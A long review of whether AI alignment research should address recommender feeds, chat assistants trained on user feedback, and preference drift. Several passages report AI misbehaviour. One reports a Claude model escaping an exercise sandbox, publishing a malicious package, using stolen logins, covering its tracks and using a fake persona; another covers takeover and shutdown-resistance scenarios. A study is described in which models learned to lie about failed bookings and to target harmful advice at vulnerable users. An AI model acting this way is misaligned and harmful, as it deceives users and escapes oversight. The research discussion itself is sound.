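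The estimate compares today's feeds with better ones, so it does not depend on today's feeds doing harm. This became important in 2021, when the estimate's authors, prompted by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, added a note that the evidence of concrete harms was weak and speculative.

They judged the problem neglected because probably fewer than 100 people worldwide were working full-time on aligning recommenders rather than raising engagement. They thought a research field of 10 to 30 people, working for three to five years, might bring wide adoption of aligned recommenders three years closer. But they expected companies to adopt them eventually anyway, and regarded this as the most serious objection to their proposal.

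They also conceded that success could do damage:

- People who come to trust well-behaved recommenders might hand more decisions to AI. If the methods then failed on more capable systems, the *false confidence* would have made things worse.
- The technology has a *dual use*, because a company that can turn anger down can also turn it up, or hide criticism of itself.
- *Partial alignment* might replace obvious faults with subtle ones. A feed that filters out anger could also suppress justified anger about a genocide or a bungled response to a hurricane.

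### What the work would look like

Vendrov and Nixon did not say which solutions to try. Two years later they joined Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in writing *What are you optimizing for?*, which begins by describing how platforms already fix their recommenders. Staff notice and define a problem such as clickbait, collect examples that people have labeled, train a classifier on them, and change the ranking so that users see less of it.

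This has worked for many problems, but only one at a time and often after the damage has spread. Staff tend to notice problems that affect them and their friends, and they apply their own moral views. A fix can also create a problem that is harder to measure. Optimizing for time spent instead of clicks, as YouTube did, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

The paper therefore recommends four things from alignment research and related fields: better measures of alignment, a role for the people affected, systems that learn values through continuing interaction, and judgments that people make after reflection. In one project it describes, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a food-delivery charity each helped build a model of their own priorities. The models then voted on how to distribute the food. The project's researchers reported that the results were fairer and that participants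 saw them as fairer.

### The Netflix engineer's objection

An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender replied to Vendrov and Nixon that they had not explained how to measure alignment. The engineer argued that people surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so the system is already aligned in a basic sense. Few users rate what they watch, and some say they want uplifting documentaries but then watch crime shows. If following their stated wishes made more of them cancel, it would be unclear what they really wanted. The engineer added that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, so its interests should match its users' as long as people pay for what they want.

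Beating random suggestions is a very low standard. A better one, which another commenter proposed, is whether users are better off with the recommender than without it. That commenter had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the commenter wanted.

Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning people to different rankings and comparing how they fare. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) did so with 9,386 people over six months, and its measures included well-being and knowledge of the news. *What are you optimizing for?* points out that governments already use sets of well-being measures. It also suggests showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking how well that use matched their goals.

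Another approach compares a feed with its user's values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 users of X about 19 basic values. They scored the posts in each person's feeds on the same values, and compared the algorithm's selection with posts from accounts the person followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that fitted them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

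These studies show that alignment can be measured, but they do not provide a single number to maximize. A feed that showed people only what they agreed with would score well on Epstein and colleagues' measure, and Epstein warns that ranking by stated values could produce an echo chamber. The engineer's question about cancellations also remains partly open. Netflix could ask former subscribers whether they are glad they left, but it could not learn from a survey how much revenue to give up for their sake.

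Companies may have little reason to act on such measurements. In June 2025 Sam Altman again used feeds as his example of misaligned AI, because they exploit short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in *Thanks For the Memos* that feeds are clearly aligned with the companies that run them. If he is right that everyone knows how to align feeds much better with users, and why companies don't, more alignment research would change little.

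Vendrov took the opposite position in the discussion of the 2019 proposal. He believed that most companies would adopt a well-tested measure of value to users, even if it somewhat reduced short-term growth, and he noted that Twitter had asked researchers for ways to measure the health of its conversations. Facebook's record partly supports both positions. In 2017 and 2018 the company changed its ranking to favor "meaningful social interactions" as a stand-in for well-being, but by 2021 it had published nothing on whether users were better off.

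## The view that research should concentrate on language models and agents

Rohin Shah, whose comments led Vendrov and Nixon to qualify their claims about harm, saw little reason for alignment researchers to prioritize recommenders. In 2021 Shah went through the most widely read arguments for worrying about recommenders and explained why they had not convinced him. His position was "who knows if there's a major problem with recommender systems or not", and he thought there were probably better arguments that fewer people had read.

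### Weak evidence and no clear problem

Vendrov and Nixon had backed their claims about harm with four links. Shah ignored two because they were news articles. A third was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm. The last was a paper on phones reducing people's cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why anyone should blame recommenders for that when email could as easily be the cause.

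He made a similar complaint about an interview with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp, which has no recommender and so works as a rough control group, also has bad outcomes. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, as though this supported his case. If a service without ranking does similar damage, ranking may not be the cause. But a single comparison can't settle the matter, because message forwarding and ranked feeds could cause harm in different ways.

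Shah also would not defer to people who study recommenders. As far as he could tell, they had taken up the subject because of the same bad arguments, so he was not surprised that they still saw problems. That suspicion applies equally to people who study AI takeover, most of whom presumably chose the subject because it worried them.

Vendrov accepted the criticism and said he should have made his uncertainty clearer and emphasized the harms less, since his case did not depend on them. Researchers have since run large field experiments on feeds, so whether this part of Shah's critique holds now depends on their results.

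Shah also argued that we can't tell whether a change to recommenders will help if nobody can say what is wrong with them. In that case, the huge scale of feeds isn't a reason to change them, because it multiplies mistakes as well as improvements. Vendrov disagreed because he thought some changes would be very good even if feeds caused no particular problem. His examples were optimizing for people's judgments after reflection, letting people state their wishes in plain language, and opening the systems to outside researchers.

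Shah answered by describing how each could go wrong. A company might be able to afford only a few thousand reflective judgments, and a reward model trained on so few could give high scores to something terrible that they did not cover, such as posts encouraging suicidal people to kill themselves. Users who can tell the recommender what they want might ask for proof that their political opponents are awful. Outsiders who examine the system might find gender biases, and the scandal might force the company to drop the recommender.

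These stories are hypothetical, and Shah offered them only to illustrate the uncertainty. Companies can reduce that uncertainty by trying a change on a small share of users and measuring how it affects them. The argument is therefore weaker than it looks for effects that appear within months, but not for slow changes in a whole society, which such a trial would miss.

### Would the lessons carry over?

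Vendrov and Nixon argued mainly that work on recommenders would help align AGI. Shah thought this was "dominated by just working directly on AI alignment". The two kinds of work need similar skills, so he didn't expect many people to be better suited to recommenders.

Vendrov and Nixon's own numbers support him here. They cited an estimate that doubling the money spent on AGI alignment, then about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk from AI by about 1%. They guessed that about 100 more people could solve much of the recommender problem within a few years, and that this would reduce AI risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. A hundred researchers would probably cost at least $10 million a year, so spending a similar amount on AGI alignment would reduce AI risk 10 to 100 times as much. This comparison leaves out the direct benefits of recommender work to users, and Vendrov put little trust in any of the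 figures.

The case for direct work has since grown stronger because researchers no longer depend on toy worlds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that AI capabilities will improve without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research. If so, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models before the next one arrives, and current language models resemble future ones more closely than any recommender's feed does.

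### Plans and habits

Shah had another reason to expect little spillover. He thought the core feature of the alignment problem was a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in situations it has not seen before, and he said recommenders do not do this.

Vendrov called this "the real crux". A small but growing fraction of recommenders were trained with reinforcement learning, and he said these could produce and carry out complex new sequences of actions toward an objective. They also constantly met new situations because the world around them kept changing. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. Most reinforcement learning systems he knew of seemed better described as repeating what had worked in the past. He allowed possible exceptions only for the largest projects, such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go.

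Suppose a video feed learns, by trial and error on millions of people, that a cliffhanger late in the evening brings viewers back the next day. It will keep showing cliffhangers at that hour. A system that can plan could also respond to something new, such as a rival app that pays people to watch, by working out a strategy nobody had tried. Aligning the feed might teach researchers little about aligning the planner.

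But a feed can harm its users without planning. If some sequence of posts makes people easier to please with low-quality content, the feed might find that sequence by trial and error and repeat it. Shah's answer is therefore a good reply to the hope of spillovers, but a poor one to Stuart Russell's worry that feeds change what people want.

### Have recommenders begun to plan?

Recent work at large platforms mostly fits Shah's description. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues explain how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, tries to get people to return in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). They say reinforcement learning remains difficult to deploy in production because it needs a lot of data, must choose among an enormous number of items, and depends on rewards that may not suit every part of the app.

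Instead, the researchers looked for early signs that a user would come back. They studied people who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks, and examined what preceded a rise to three or more days a week over the next two weeks. About 4% made this change. Saving images and following long chains of related ones were among the best predictors, while skimming many topics was a negative predictor after adjusting for how much each person had seen. Pinterest then rewarded its rankers for the behaviors that predicted more frequent use, and return visits rose. The goal is long-term, but the engineers made the long-term predictions, and the software still predicts what people will do soon.

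Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, has gone further by building recommenders that write out their reasoning before choosing items. *OneRec-Think* (2025) calls the company's earlier models "implicit predictors" and reports that the reasoning version raised time spent in the app by 0.159%. Its successor, described in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), infers which interests explain a person's history and how those interests have developed, then picks items to match. Kuaishou now uses it in advertising, according to *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026). Both models reason about what a person will like next, which is different from planning how to change that person over the coming months.

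Academic research is moving faster toward planning. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) combines a language model that plans which categories to show with a reinforcement learner that picks the items. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed recommenders built around language-model agents and found about 30 papers from 2024 and 90 from 2025. Over 40% of the papers they reviewed concerned a single agent that plans, acts and checks its work, although many of the systems still output a ranked list at the end.

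According to Lin and colleagues, such an agent can interpret a goal stated in ordinary language, such as a week's holiday on a budget, and ask questions about it. Because it converses with its users, research on language agents would already cover much of its behavior. That research would not cover a recommender that planned over months without ever conversing with its users.

### Harm that nobody can undo

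The argument from stakes is compatible with feeds causing harm. A platform can reverse a bad ranking change, as YouTube did when it stopped ranking by clicks, even if it can't give people back the hours they lost. Shah and colleagues limit their paper to significant harms to humanity, and say developers cannot wait to see these happen before deciding how to prevent them. They also find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030.

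Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks there may be less time than that. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

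That figure is one expert's judgment, with no past takeovers to check it against. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that Christiano had long expected AI to develop gradually and be made safe, which gives his estimate some weight. The argument would also hold with a much lower estimate, since even a 1% chance of permanently losing control would matter more than most harms that people attribute to feeds.

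AI companies' own tests provide more concrete evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it first tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number that the email provider required. When this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that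 they were real.

This is the kind of behavior Shah had in mind, because the model met obstacles that nobody had prepared it for and found ways around them. A feed that can only reorder posts has no comparable range of actions. Researchers can also study such incidents directly. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic is unsure how well these results carry over to the real world.

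The incidents are still far from a takeover. Anthropic had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and the models had instructions to attack something. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account that the model did cover its tracks in this case and used a fake persona to persuade a human maintainer to accept its code.

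The argument from stakes supports research on preventing takeover, which is only part of the research on language models. Jha and colleagues point out that work to make a model more reliable or more aware of its situation could also make a misaligned model better at evading oversight. Christiano's warning alone doesn't justify reducing a chatbot's factual errors instead of working on feeds.

Feeds could also matter in a takeover. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that, according to Christiano, an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and create confusion about who was to blame. Some of that confusion would presumably spread through feeds, so people concerned only with takeover have some reason to want feeds that are hard to manipulate.

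### Leaving feeds and prices to others

Alignment researchers might also leave recommenders, rankers and pricing systems to people who have more power over them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks from their recommenders and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes software for setting rents. Economists study how pricing algorithms affect competition, and platform staff can change a ranking directly. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that thousands of people worked on recommenders in some way, although few of them focused on alignment.

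Shah and colleagues limit their own work for a related reason. They set aside *structural risks*, which arise when many people, organizations or AI systems interact, and which no single change to one of them would have prevented. Addressing these risks often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply. Competition for attention fits this description fairly well, because a platform that stops pushing for engagement may lose its users to one that continues.

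The weakness of this argument is that the other groups have goals of their own. Pinterest's engineers replaced a short-term objective with a longer-term one, but they still wanted people to come back, and people can come back without being glad they did. Competition authorities have little reason to ask whether a feed changes its users' tastes. Shah himself said altruists would have an advantage over company staff if the company's incentives differed from what is good for people.

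Vendrov and Nixon thought companies would invest too little in some of the research until someone else had shown that it worked, because it was too risky for a company to fund and rivals would share in the benefits. This gap would justify a small research field on feeds, with most alignment researchers still working on language models.

### If silent recommenders learned to plan

Suppose a platform built a silent recommender that could plan a six-month sequence of posts to raise a new user's total viewing. Shah's claim that recommenders do not plan would be false. His case against spillovers would also be weaker, because methods for controlling this recommender might work on other systems that plan. Working directly on language agents could still be the better choice, since they can do more and leave written reasoning for researchers to examine.

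The lack of evidence for harm would become less reassuring, because experiments on older feeds would reveal little about a system that pursued strategies those feeds never used. But defining a good feed would be no easier, so Shah's point about undefined problems would still apply, and a badly chosen objective would do more harm in a system that plans.

The argument from stakes would also mostly hold. A planner that can only order posts cannot steal passwords or copy itself to another computer, and its owner can switch it off. The exception would be a slow change in what millions of people believe or want, which might be hard to reverse by the time anyone noticed. Regulators and platform staff would still have the authority to act, but they would need ways to detect a plan spread over months of ordinary-looking recommendations. Alignment researchers would be well placed to help develop these.

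## The view that chat assistants and silent optimizers pose the same problem

A third view holds that chat assistants and silent optimizers pose the same problem, whereas the first two treat them as separate subjects that compete for researchers' time. Companies tune both kinds of system on what people do or say shortly after seeing an output, and an output that pleases someone now may be bad for them over a year. On this view, the problem depends on which human response a company trains its system to increase, regardless of whether the system talks.

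### Alignment myopia

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), written at Google and published in November, comes close to this position. It defines *alignment myopia* as a narrow focus on what people prefer in the moment, with too little attention to longer-term consequences. A person's choice between two answers shows which one they like better now, but it gives little evidence of whether a year of such answers would leave them more capable or more dependent.

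Denton and colleagues look for such gaps in four facets of well-being:

| Facet | What people gain now | What long use may cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Faster work, less effort, help with missing skills | Critical thinking, recall and expertise |
| Social health | Company, advice, practice for hard conversations | Social skills and patience with other people |
| Affective well-being | Comfort at any hour | Emotional resilience and independence |
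| Identity and agency | Confidence, a place to explore without judgment | Trust in their own judgment, a sense of owning their work |

The evidence for the last column is uneven because the paper reviews other people's research, some of it speculative. One of the stronger studies followed cancer specialists for a year and found that their early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Another study found that flattering AI made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. The claim that private comfort from chatbots will weaken public grief and solidarity is much more speculative. Long use can also help people. Denton and colleagues cite findings that AI companions reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have some social life. They also say that training is only one cause of the harms they list.

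They draw a lesson from recommenders. Platforms first optimized for clicks, views and likes, then realized that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests and began to optimize for "long-term value". But the platforms mostly measured this by whether people kept coming back, and people also keep coming back to addictive products.

Trying to cure a recommender's "myopia" only by lengthening its horizon could make things worse, because a long-horizon feed can gain from changing people's tastes. Denton and colleagues want a longer horizon combined with a different measure, human well-being, and they admit that nobody has solved this for recommenders. Tracing a change over months to one behavior of one model is hard, and the evidence usually arrives after the model's release.

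They also explain in a footnote that by "AI" they mean conversational systems built on language models, because these have spread so quickly into daily life, although several of their arguments extend to other machine learning. So even here, they draw lessons from feeds for research on chat but do not study feeds themselves.

### Training assistants on their users' reactions

On the third view, an assistant trained on users' quick reactions will develop faults like those of a feed trained on clicks. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

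OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

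OpenAI's update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. A platform that keeps a ranker because clicks went up makes the same kind of decision. OpenAI changed several things at once, though, so it's unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

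A Meta experiment separates the effect more cleanly. Users of the company's assistant can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts and added its predictions to the assistant's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three assistants that differed only in the weight on hearts, sending each at least a million real prompts:

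| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | about −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | about −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The assistant with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed only gibberish or "ok". Both assistants trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without them.

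Han and colleagues say they drew on recommenders, which have long learned from clicks and likes. But their assistant's fault was in some ways the reverse of a feed's, because it ended conversations early, which could reduce how much people use the product over time. Training on quick reactions can evidently distort an assistant, but how it does so depends on which reaction the company rewards.

### What training can find when a few users reward harm

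Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback could produce faults more serious than saying goodbye too often. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. The simulated users rated the replies, the researchers retrained the model on the ratings, and the cycle repeated. The conversations began from about 128,000 situations in four settings.

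In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted it to. It learned to say a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, since the user could not see the error. It also learned to play down the dangers of risky actions users were considering and to agree strongly with extreme political opinions.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only a minority of users reward bad advice. Even when that minority was 2%, the model learned to recognize these users from their background information and gave harmful advice only to them. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 20 who got this advice, so the group's average would hardly change. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

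The obvious remedies worked poorly. Harm persisted in the therapy setting even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of the trip.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote some of them to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn in training if such users exist, but not how common they are. The model also did not learn to influence users over many exchanges. Most training covered one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried up to ten, the training was too unstable to produce more harm.

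Their discussion also distinguishes between training on paid annotators' judgments and training on users' reactions. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When the judge is the user, the model can adapt to that user's particular weaknesses. A feed always learns from the people it serves, so an assistant trained on its own users' reactions may have more in common with a feed than with an assistant trained on annotators' comparisons. An assistant that learns to write code by passing automatic tests has less in common with either.

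### Scoring replies like posts

Some developers now choose chat replies in almost exactly the way a platform chooses posts. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) describe how they tuned Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after a reply, such as agreeing, complaining, reporting an insight or returning within a few days. Each reply's score is a weighted sum of these predictions, like a feed's ranking score.

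In one version of the method, the system drafts several replies, scores them and sends the best. Drafting many replies is too slow for a live product, so Zhu and colleagues used pairs of high- and low-scoring replies to train the chatbot to write the better kind directly.

They compared different weights by replaying the openings of 1,500 real conversations with simulated users. Rewarding only the prediction that a user would return raised predicted retention less than half as much as rewarding a mixture of 26 signals. Whether someone returns next week depends very little on any one reply, so the prediction hardly differed between candidate replies. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the mixture's gain.

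But users who got agreeable replies also wrote shorter messages. They showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to their disclosing less, not to their feeling better. Weights that favored insight and commitment to change raised insight but barely affected predicted retention. In this simulation, the replies that pleased users were not the ones that helped them, and pleasing users did more to bring them back.

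The mixture was meant to prevent this, and in a live test the resulting chatbot improved both retention and the signs of therapeutic progress. Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a goal because people can't benefit from a support service they have left, and because Ash users who engage more also tend to improve more on a depression questionnaire. But the causation could run the other way, since people who are getting better may be more willing to continue.

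Meta used a similar approach for its AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained these models one reply at a time, mainly on annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging. They then tested each new version on users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch raised both how often people chatted and how much they chatted, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. As with LinkedIn's feed, each decision concerned only the next response, but Meta favored versions that raised total chatting over a longer period.

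The exception was a version that the reward model scored above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user prompts. People chatted 2.9% less with that version, and the team afterward treated such high win rates as a warning. Nie and colleagues also decided not to use predicted thumbs-up ratings as a direct target for reinforcement learning, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

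Over the first several versions, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so tuning for engagement did not make everything worse. A feed has no close equivalent because its users don't give it instructions.

### Language models inside the feed

Recommenders have been moving toward language models at the same time. LinkedIn's feed used to collect candidate posts from several systems, including a chronological index of a member's network and a list of topics trending nearby. VentureBeat reports that the company has replaced five of these with one system based on a language model. LinkedIn described the change in a technical post on March 12, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

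The model reads a prompt containing information about a member or post and converts it into numbers for matching. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test in which engagement rose, with significant gains among newer members, who often have few connections. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that LinkedIn took a further step in November and now summarizes each member's profile and posting history, then judges how well a post matches the summary on factors such as topic, job title and seniority. A member could in principle read and correct a written summary, which is hardly possible with a list of numbers.

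Kuaishou, the Chinese video company, has gone further with *generative recommendation*, in which the model generates the item to recommend. In *Align³GR*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) give each item a short code that works like a word in the model's vocabulary. The model reads the codes of items a person has used and generates the code of the next one to show. They then train the model with direct preference optimization, which developers also use on chat assistants. The training first contrasts items that users liked with items they disliked, and later with items they felt neutral about.

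The two fields share the word "alignment" as well as the method. Ye and colleagues say they are "aligning" the model with users' interests and with business objectives. This is alignment in the sense of Task Reliability, which leaves open whether the result is good for users or society. Other researchers use language models to reorder feeds by people's stated values, so the same technology can also serve quite different goals.

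### Assistants that start the conversation

The clearest difference between an assistant and a feed has been that the assistant waits for a request, but that is changing. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse. In October, the Singaporean news outlet CNA reported that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half.

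An assistant that acts unprompted has to decide what deserves its user's attention, which is a recommender's job. Suppose an agent sends one suggestion every morning, and its developer trains it to make suggestions that users act on. The agent is in effect a feed with one item a day, except that it can write the item for each user. It might learn to suggest what the user would be glad to have done, or whatever is hardest to ignore, and the training signal would be the same in both cases.

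Advertising could make the two kinds of system even more alike. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. When advertisers pay for a service, the company can earn money from each additional minute of use and has a reason to favor some products over others. Subscriptions weaken these incentives but don't remove them, because people who use a service every day are less likely to cancel it.

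### A conversation can be read, questioned and refused

Chat assistants and feeds may need different remedies even when their incentives are the same. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery in a single reply, and OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of completing the release. A feed can do harm through a sequence of posts that are each unobjectionable, so there may be no single output for a user to complain about. Someone who suspects an assistant of flattery can also tell it to stop or ask it for the best case against their plan. A feed's user can scroll past a post or mark it as "not interested", but can't ask why it was there.

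Conversation also lets people state needs that click records would not reveal. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of recommenders that converse, gives the example of someone who wants a film for an eight-year-old girl about a heroine fighting monsters, but without guns or gore. *Coraline* meets the whole request, while *Resident Evil* matches only the plot. Hao and colleagues argue that the usual safety training for language models misses such cases because it applies the same rules to everyone. Their training method led to up to 96.5% fewer violations of personal limits than the recommender that otherwise gave the best suggestions. The method depends on what people reveal in conversation, so it would be of little use to a feed that only observes what they watch.

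These advantages have limits. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, users could read every reply about their booking and still not know that it had failed. When the researchers let one of the trained models reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Questioning such a model might only produce the same justification. The 98% of users who received proper advice could have read all their own conversations without finding anything wrong.

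The slow harms in Denton and colleagues' table would be just as hard to see. A doctor may gradually lose expertise while getting a correct and useful answer from the assistant every time. To detect the loss, researchers would have to follow people for months and compare them with others who used the assistant less or differently. They would need much the same kind of study to learn whether a feed had changed someone's tastes. The third view is most convincing here, because the two research communities could share measures of well-being and methods for long studies.

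The view is less convincing when applied to fixes. A developer can rewrite an assistant's instructions, train it on better answers or have another model check each reply before the user sees it. A platform mostly selects what other people have written, and a check on each post would miss harm that comes from the selection as a whole. A fix for flattery in chatbots would therefore leave much of the work on feeds undone.

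## Do these systems learn to change what people want?

A feed that changes its users' tastes may have learned to do so as a long-term strategy, as Stuart Russell fears, or the change may have built up click by click without one. A company could prevent the strategy by making its system optimize only for immediate results, but that might not stop the gradual change. Theory and simulation can show which systems produce which kind of change, but measuring how strongly people respond requires experiments on real users.

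### Two routes to the same taste

Suppose a feed shows a user one item per round for ten rounds. The user clicks on neutral items with probability 0.5. The probability of a click on a type A item starts at 0.45 and rises by 0.1 each time the feed shows one, up to 0.9. The system always knows the current probabilities.

A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.45 and picks the neutral item. The comparison never changes, so over ten rounds it gets 5.0 clicks on average. A long-horizon system shows A every time and gets

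0.45 + 0.55 + 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.85 + (5 × 0.9) = 7.75

It falls slightly behind in the first round, catches up in the second and leads from the third.

Real systems have to learn the probabilities, so they sometimes show an item just to find out how people react, which engineers call exploration. If the myopic system shows A once, A's probability rises to 0.55. That is higher than the probability for the neutral items, so the system shows A in every later round. If it first shows A in the opening round, its feed is identical to the long-horizon system's, and the user ends up with the same taste for A.

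One chance showing is enough here only because A starts so close to the neutral items. If A started at 0.25, one showing would raise it only to 0.35, and the myopic system would go back to neutral items. A would need three chance showings to take the lead. A long-horizon system would still choose A, because ten showings would yield 6.55 clicks. Planning therefore makes the most difference when a change in taste reduces clicks for some time before it increases them.

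### Drift without a plan

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked when the feedback loop between a recommender and its user pushes the user's interests to extremes. In their simplest model, each showing of an item changes the user's interest in it from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. With b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, if k is 0.1, interest reaches 2.6 after ten showings and keeps growing. If k is −0.1, it drops to 0.35 after ten showings and keeps falling toward zero, as it might for someone who tires of a song.

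Jiang and colleagues call runaway interest *degenerate*, and they proved conditions under which it occurs when interest changes partly by chance. Interest is weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit, even if it sometimes returns. Roughly, this happens if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. Interest is strongly degenerate if its distance eventually stays beyond any limit. That also requires that each step be limited in size and that, once interest is extreme, it move outward by at least some fixed amount on average.

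Whether people meet the stronger condition is a question for psychology. Jiang and colleagues think a recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that depends on the users.

In their simulation, the choice of recommender greatly affected the speed. Each of five recommenders showed the user five items from a pool of 100 at every step, for 5,000 steps. Each time an item was shown, the user's interest in it shifted by a small amount specific to that item, in one direction if the user clicked and in the other if the user ignored it. One recommender picked items at random, and two learned from clicks while continuing to explore. An "oracle" knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five items. An "optimal oracle" showed the items in which interest would grow fastest.

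Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to five items. The optimal oracle changed users' interests fastest. The ordinary oracle came second, ahead of both learners, although it was entirely myopic and its only advantage was knowing exactly what the user liked at each moment. Random recommendations also changed interests, but much more slowly.

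Jiang and colleagues found that the best protection was continual exploration combined with a steady supply of new items. When the pool of items grew at a constant rate, interests stopped drifting without limit under the random recommender and both learners, but not under the oracles. Real platforms get new posts every second, which should help, but an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, so a thousand new posts attacking the same politician may count as only one.

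A different model makes high ratings look suspicious. In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, people move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. Let c be a person's affinity for an item, from −1 to 1, and let η measure how strongly each showing affects them. If the feed shows the same item t times, affinity changes from c₀ to cₜ according to

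1/cₜ² − 1 = (1/c₀² − 1) / (1 + η)²ᵗ

With η = 0.1, an initial affinity of 0.2 grows to 0.47 after ten showings and 0.96 after thirty. A feed could repeatedly show something the user barely liked and soon get almost perfect ratings. No one could tell from those ratings whether the user had originally preferred something else. The model leaves out boredom, though Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations.

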